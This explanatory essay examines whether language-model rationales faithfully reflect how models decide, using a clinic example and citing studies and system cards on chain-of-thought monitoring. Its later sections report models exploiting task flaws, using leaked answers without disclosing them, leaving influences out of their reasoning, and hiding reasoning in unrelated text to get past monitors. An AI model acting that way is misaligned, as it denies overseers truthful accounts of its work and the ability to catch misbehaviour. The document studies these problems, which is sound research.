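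Nothing left out of a valid proof can make its conclusion false, but a rationale can leave out a fact that counts against its recommendation. If the patient's record shows that her father and brother had heart attacks in their forties and the rationale omits this, every statement in the rationale can be true and the recommendation still be poor. Hase and Potts note in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that a chain of thought can interpret evidence selectively to reach a conclusion that seems predetermined. The cardiologist therefore has to read the record as well as the rationale, so the rationale saves less work than it first appears to. A bad argument also doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because models sometimes correct a written mistake without saying so.

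The clinic's manager instead wants to know how the model will treat the next patient, a 62-year-old with the same test results. The rationale mentions age, so the manager expects the model to recommend tests. This prediction is reliable only if the rationale has explanatory faithfulness. Rationales help with such predictions on average, but Mayne and colleagues found that 5% to 15% of rationales misled every simulator.

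*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* examines which differences between two cases made a misleading rationale more likely. When models predicted people's incomes, the risk was about 1.4 times as high if the two people differed in education and 1.25 times as high if they differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task, and were not mainly concealing social bias.

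That average would not satisfy an auditor who wants to know whether this patient's sex, or her remark about stress, affected the recommendation. The auditor needs disclosure of one particular factor, which a model may have learned to leave out because people seldom write down improper reasons. Good predictions are little evidence of that disclosure, because if such remarks changed only one recommendation in 50, a rationale that never mentioned them could still predict nearly all the others.

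A rationale that mentions the remark gives the auditor much stronger evidence than one that doesn't. Suppose that remarks like hers change 100 of every 1,000 recommendations, and that the model never reports an influence that wasn't there. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a disclosure rate of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the hint test. At that rate, 25 rationales would mention the remark and 975 would not, but the remark would still have changed the recommendation in 75 of those 975 cases. So if a rationale doesn't mention the remark, the chance that the remark was decisive falls only from 10% to 7.7%. With a disclosure rate of 90%, it would fall to 1.1%.

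Finally, a doctor at the clinic may know that the ECG machine was faulty that day. The doctor deletes the statement about the ECG from the rationale and has the model draw a new conclusion. This can work only if the model is causally faithful. If it takes its answer directly from the patient's record, editing the rationale won't change the decision.

Even a successful edit changes the recommendation for only one patient. To repair the model itself, its developers need to know what went wrong, which again requires explanatory faithfulness. Barez and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the car's stated rationale is that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the rationale would look for a failure to detect the cyclist instead of the classification error.

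### Why reading the rationale is not enough

Of these readers, only the cardiologist can get what they need by checking the text against the record. The others need to know how the text relates to the model, and they can't judge that from how convincing the argument is. Earlier sections showed that people's ratings of rationales partly reflect how obvious the answer is, and have almost no correlation with how well the rationales predict a model's other answers.

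Human ratings can be a poor guide to whether a rationale is useful to another model. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) trained two versions of GPT-2 on ECQA, one only to write rationales and the other also to classify answers. A BERT classifier then read the question, one of the five answer options and a rationale for or against that option, and judged whether the option was correct. Three of the researchers rated rationales for 200 items.

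| Source of rationales | Valid reasoning | Factually correct | Adds new information | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 33.8% |
| GPT-2, rationales only | 28.5% | 44.3% | 12.6% | 46.0% |
| GPT-2, rationales and classification | 10.7% | 33.3% | 21.1% | 46.8% |
| Human annotators | 49.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 94.5% |

The raters accepted the reasoning of the first GPT-2 model almost three times as often as that of the second, yet BERT did about equally well with either. Kunz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the second model's inventions gave BERT useful clues even though most were false. One question asks how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts he knew were fake, and one of the wrong options is "painful memories". The first model wrote, "Painful memories is not a feeling." The second wrote that someone "in fear of being embarrassed" is called a bad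 person. The second model's sentence makes no sense as an argument, but the words "fear" and "embarrassed" might point BERT towards a better option.

BERT could use the models' rationales only after training on rationales from the same source. When it had trained only on human rationales, its accuracy with either model's rationales was 23% to 25%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. So even when the reader is a model, a rationale's usefulness depends on what the reader has learned to do with it.

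The experiment measured usefulness rather than faithfulness, and the models were small even for 2022. Ratings and usefulness did agree on the human rationales, which were rated the most valid and helped BERT by far the most. But the annotators who wrote them knew the correct answers, and some of their rationales simply state that an option is not correct. The mismatch between ratings and usefulness appeared on only one of the two datasets, since on e-SNLI the two GPT-2 models received similar ratings and were about equally useful. The result is still a reason not to use readers' approval as a substitute for testing what a rationale does. Kunz and colleagues strongly advise against treating generated rationales as evidence of how a model made a prediction.

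If readers can't recognise an unfaithful rationale, they may accept a wrong answer because the argument for it reads well. Barez and colleagues consider this misplaced trust the core problem, especially when professionals use rationales to validate a model's recommendations. To find out how common the assumption of faithfulness is, they examined 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought, and estimate that 244 treat the chains as a way to interpret the model. The share was 38% for medical papers (16 of 42) and 63% for papers on autonomous systems (17 of 27).

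These figures show what researchers claim about rationales, but not how often a rationale leads a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis. Measuring that would require controlled experiments in which people judge right and wrong answers, with and without rationales. The experiments would also need to separate two effects, because a rationale can help readers who check it notice a mistake but make the same mistake more convincing to readers who don't.

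### Explanation, warning sign or partial information

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They require a faithful chain of thought to have sound steps, reach a conclusion that depends on those steps, and disclose all the relevant causes. To test whether the conclusion depends on the steps, they propose replacing a statement with its opposite.

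Barez and colleagues require the reasoning to be sound, which makes their standard stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's. If the clinic's model wrote that it recommended no tests because the patient blamed stress, Jacovi and Goldberg could call the rationale faithful, since it would accurately report a bad process, but Barez and colleagues could not, because the reasoning is medically unsound. Their standard suits someone who wants the rationale to justify the decision. It is less suitable for the auditor, who wants an accurate account of the model's reason even when that reason is bad.

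They accept that a rationale may give enough insight for a particular task without describing every internal computation. They also recommend keeping chains of thought for communication, as long as developers verify them by other means before relying on them as explanations.

Zaman and Srivastava report a further result in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that supports their distinction between incomplete and unfaithful rationales. In some models, more than half of the rationales that failed the hint test were faithful according to other measures, which test different properties. An incomplete rationale may be good enough for the manager, who wants a rough guide to the model's behaviour, but it is no use to the auditor if the missing factor is the patient's sex.

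*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposes using automated monitors to read models' chains of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. This can work even when the chain of thought is incomplete, as long as it reveals bad intentions often enough to be worth reading. Models that exploit flaws in their tasks have sometimes stated their intent openly, in sentences such as "Let's hack".

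They give two reasons to expect this. The first is necessity. As already noted, a model may be unable to finish a long sum without writing it down. In a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, a result computed in a late layer can reach an earlier layer only as a written token. The second is propensity, the tendency of models to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. Propensity is the weaker basis for oversight, because training or an incentive to hide reasoning could remove it without making the model less capable.

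Neither reason guarantees that a monitor will catch everything. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write only the innocent part of its reasoning, that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that an innocent-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety. They also expect the ability to monitor chains of thought to be fragile. More reinforcement learning could make chains of thought drift away from readable language, and training a model to make its chain of thought look a certain way could make the text less faithful. New architectures might reason without words.

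They make no recommendation on whether developers should show chains of thought to users. Users who saw them could report problems, but developers would come under pressure to train the text to look safe, which might destroy its value for monitoring.

Barez and colleagues deny that a rationale is enough to show that a decision is sound, while Korbak and colleagues hold that rationales can reveal some bad decisions. The clinic can consistently accept both views, although the papers' titles sound more opposed, and Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers. If the rationale gives the patient's own diagnosis as a reason for not testing her, someone should review the case, but if it lists only medical findings, the clinic should still keep its other checks.

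*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* supports a third position, that imperfect rationales still carry information about how a model decides. Noah Siegel co-wrote both this paper and Barez and colleagues' critique. The results in *A Positive Case* held when simulators read chains of thought instead of the explanations that models write for users. This is good evidence for the manager's use of rationales, where an average improvement is useful, but it helps the patient much less, because the patient needs to know about one decision.

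### What developers can measure

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish measurements of monitorability in their system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. Developers had little to publish about faithfulness at the time. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, that it did not have "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues attribute the lack of such evaluations to a "vanishing signal problem". The hint test's failure on newer models is an example of this problem.

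A year later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, included a score for "unfaithful thinking". One model runs about 4,100 test sessions with the tested model, and another judges the transcripts. The score measures behaviour in the thinking text that would surprise, in an important way, someone who had seen only the output for users. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic uses such scores mainly to compare models, because their absolute values depend on the choice of test scenarios.

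This score compares one text with another. If the clinic's model privately wrote that it would go along with the patient's view and then gave her only medical reasons, the judge could detect the mismatch. If both texts gave only medical reasons, the model would score well even if her remark had determined its answer.

Another of Anthropic's tests is closer to what the auditor needs. Researchers gave the model coding tasks in which the solution was already somewhere in the files, for example in a newer release of the same software, and checked whether its final message told the user where the solution came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. The rate was higher for Opus 5. It was lower for three other Claude models, but the sample was too small for those differences to be statistically significant. This is direct evidence of poor disclosure, but the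 transcript records the action the model failed to disclose. The test therefore doesn't show how well the model could report an influence that left no such trace.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether a monitor can work out what influenced a model or what it did. The monitor read the chain of thought, the actions and final output, or all of these, and answered questions about the model's behaviour. Some tests changed the prompt, as in the hint test. In others, the monitor had to identify the steps the model had taken to solve a problem, or say whether it had cheated. The score rises with both sensitivity and specificity, like the one Xiong and colleagues used.

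The monitor did worse with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it saw only the chain of thought. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the two models' chains of thought were similarly long.

In a test based on health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought contained what looked like an independent rationale. Yet Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. A reader who saw only the chain of thought could therefore miss an influence that was visible in the answer, so an auditor would do well to read both.

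Other results are relevant to Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity. The UK AI Security Institute tested how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without a chain of thought, measuring difficulty by the time the problem takes. That time was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. As it rises, models need to write down their reasoning for fewer tasks.

Astra could also control its chain of thought much better than Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking. It followed rules set in the prompt, such as avoiding certain words, in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, which had no apparent connection to the answer,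 and then answered correctly.

The argument from necessity did hold up on harder problems. During a programming job, OpenAI had Astra secretly solve mathematics problems that it needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to everything it wrote and did always detected this. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need no written reasoning. Because OpenAI had told the model to hide something in these cases, they don't show how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the decline in monitorability makes it important to develop ways of auditing models beyond reading their chains of thought.

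*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites Google DeepMind among the sources for a similar concern, that newer models' abilities without a chain of thought cast doubt on the future of monitoring. The paper distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the text may lack the relevant information, present it in a form that is hard to understand, or state it clearly to a monitor that still draws the wrong conclusion. A better monitor might overcome the last two failures, but it can't recover information missing from the text. Astra's short and empty chains of thought are mostly failures of the first kind. The paper reports that training for monitorability improved it, even in models where it had already declined, but leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.
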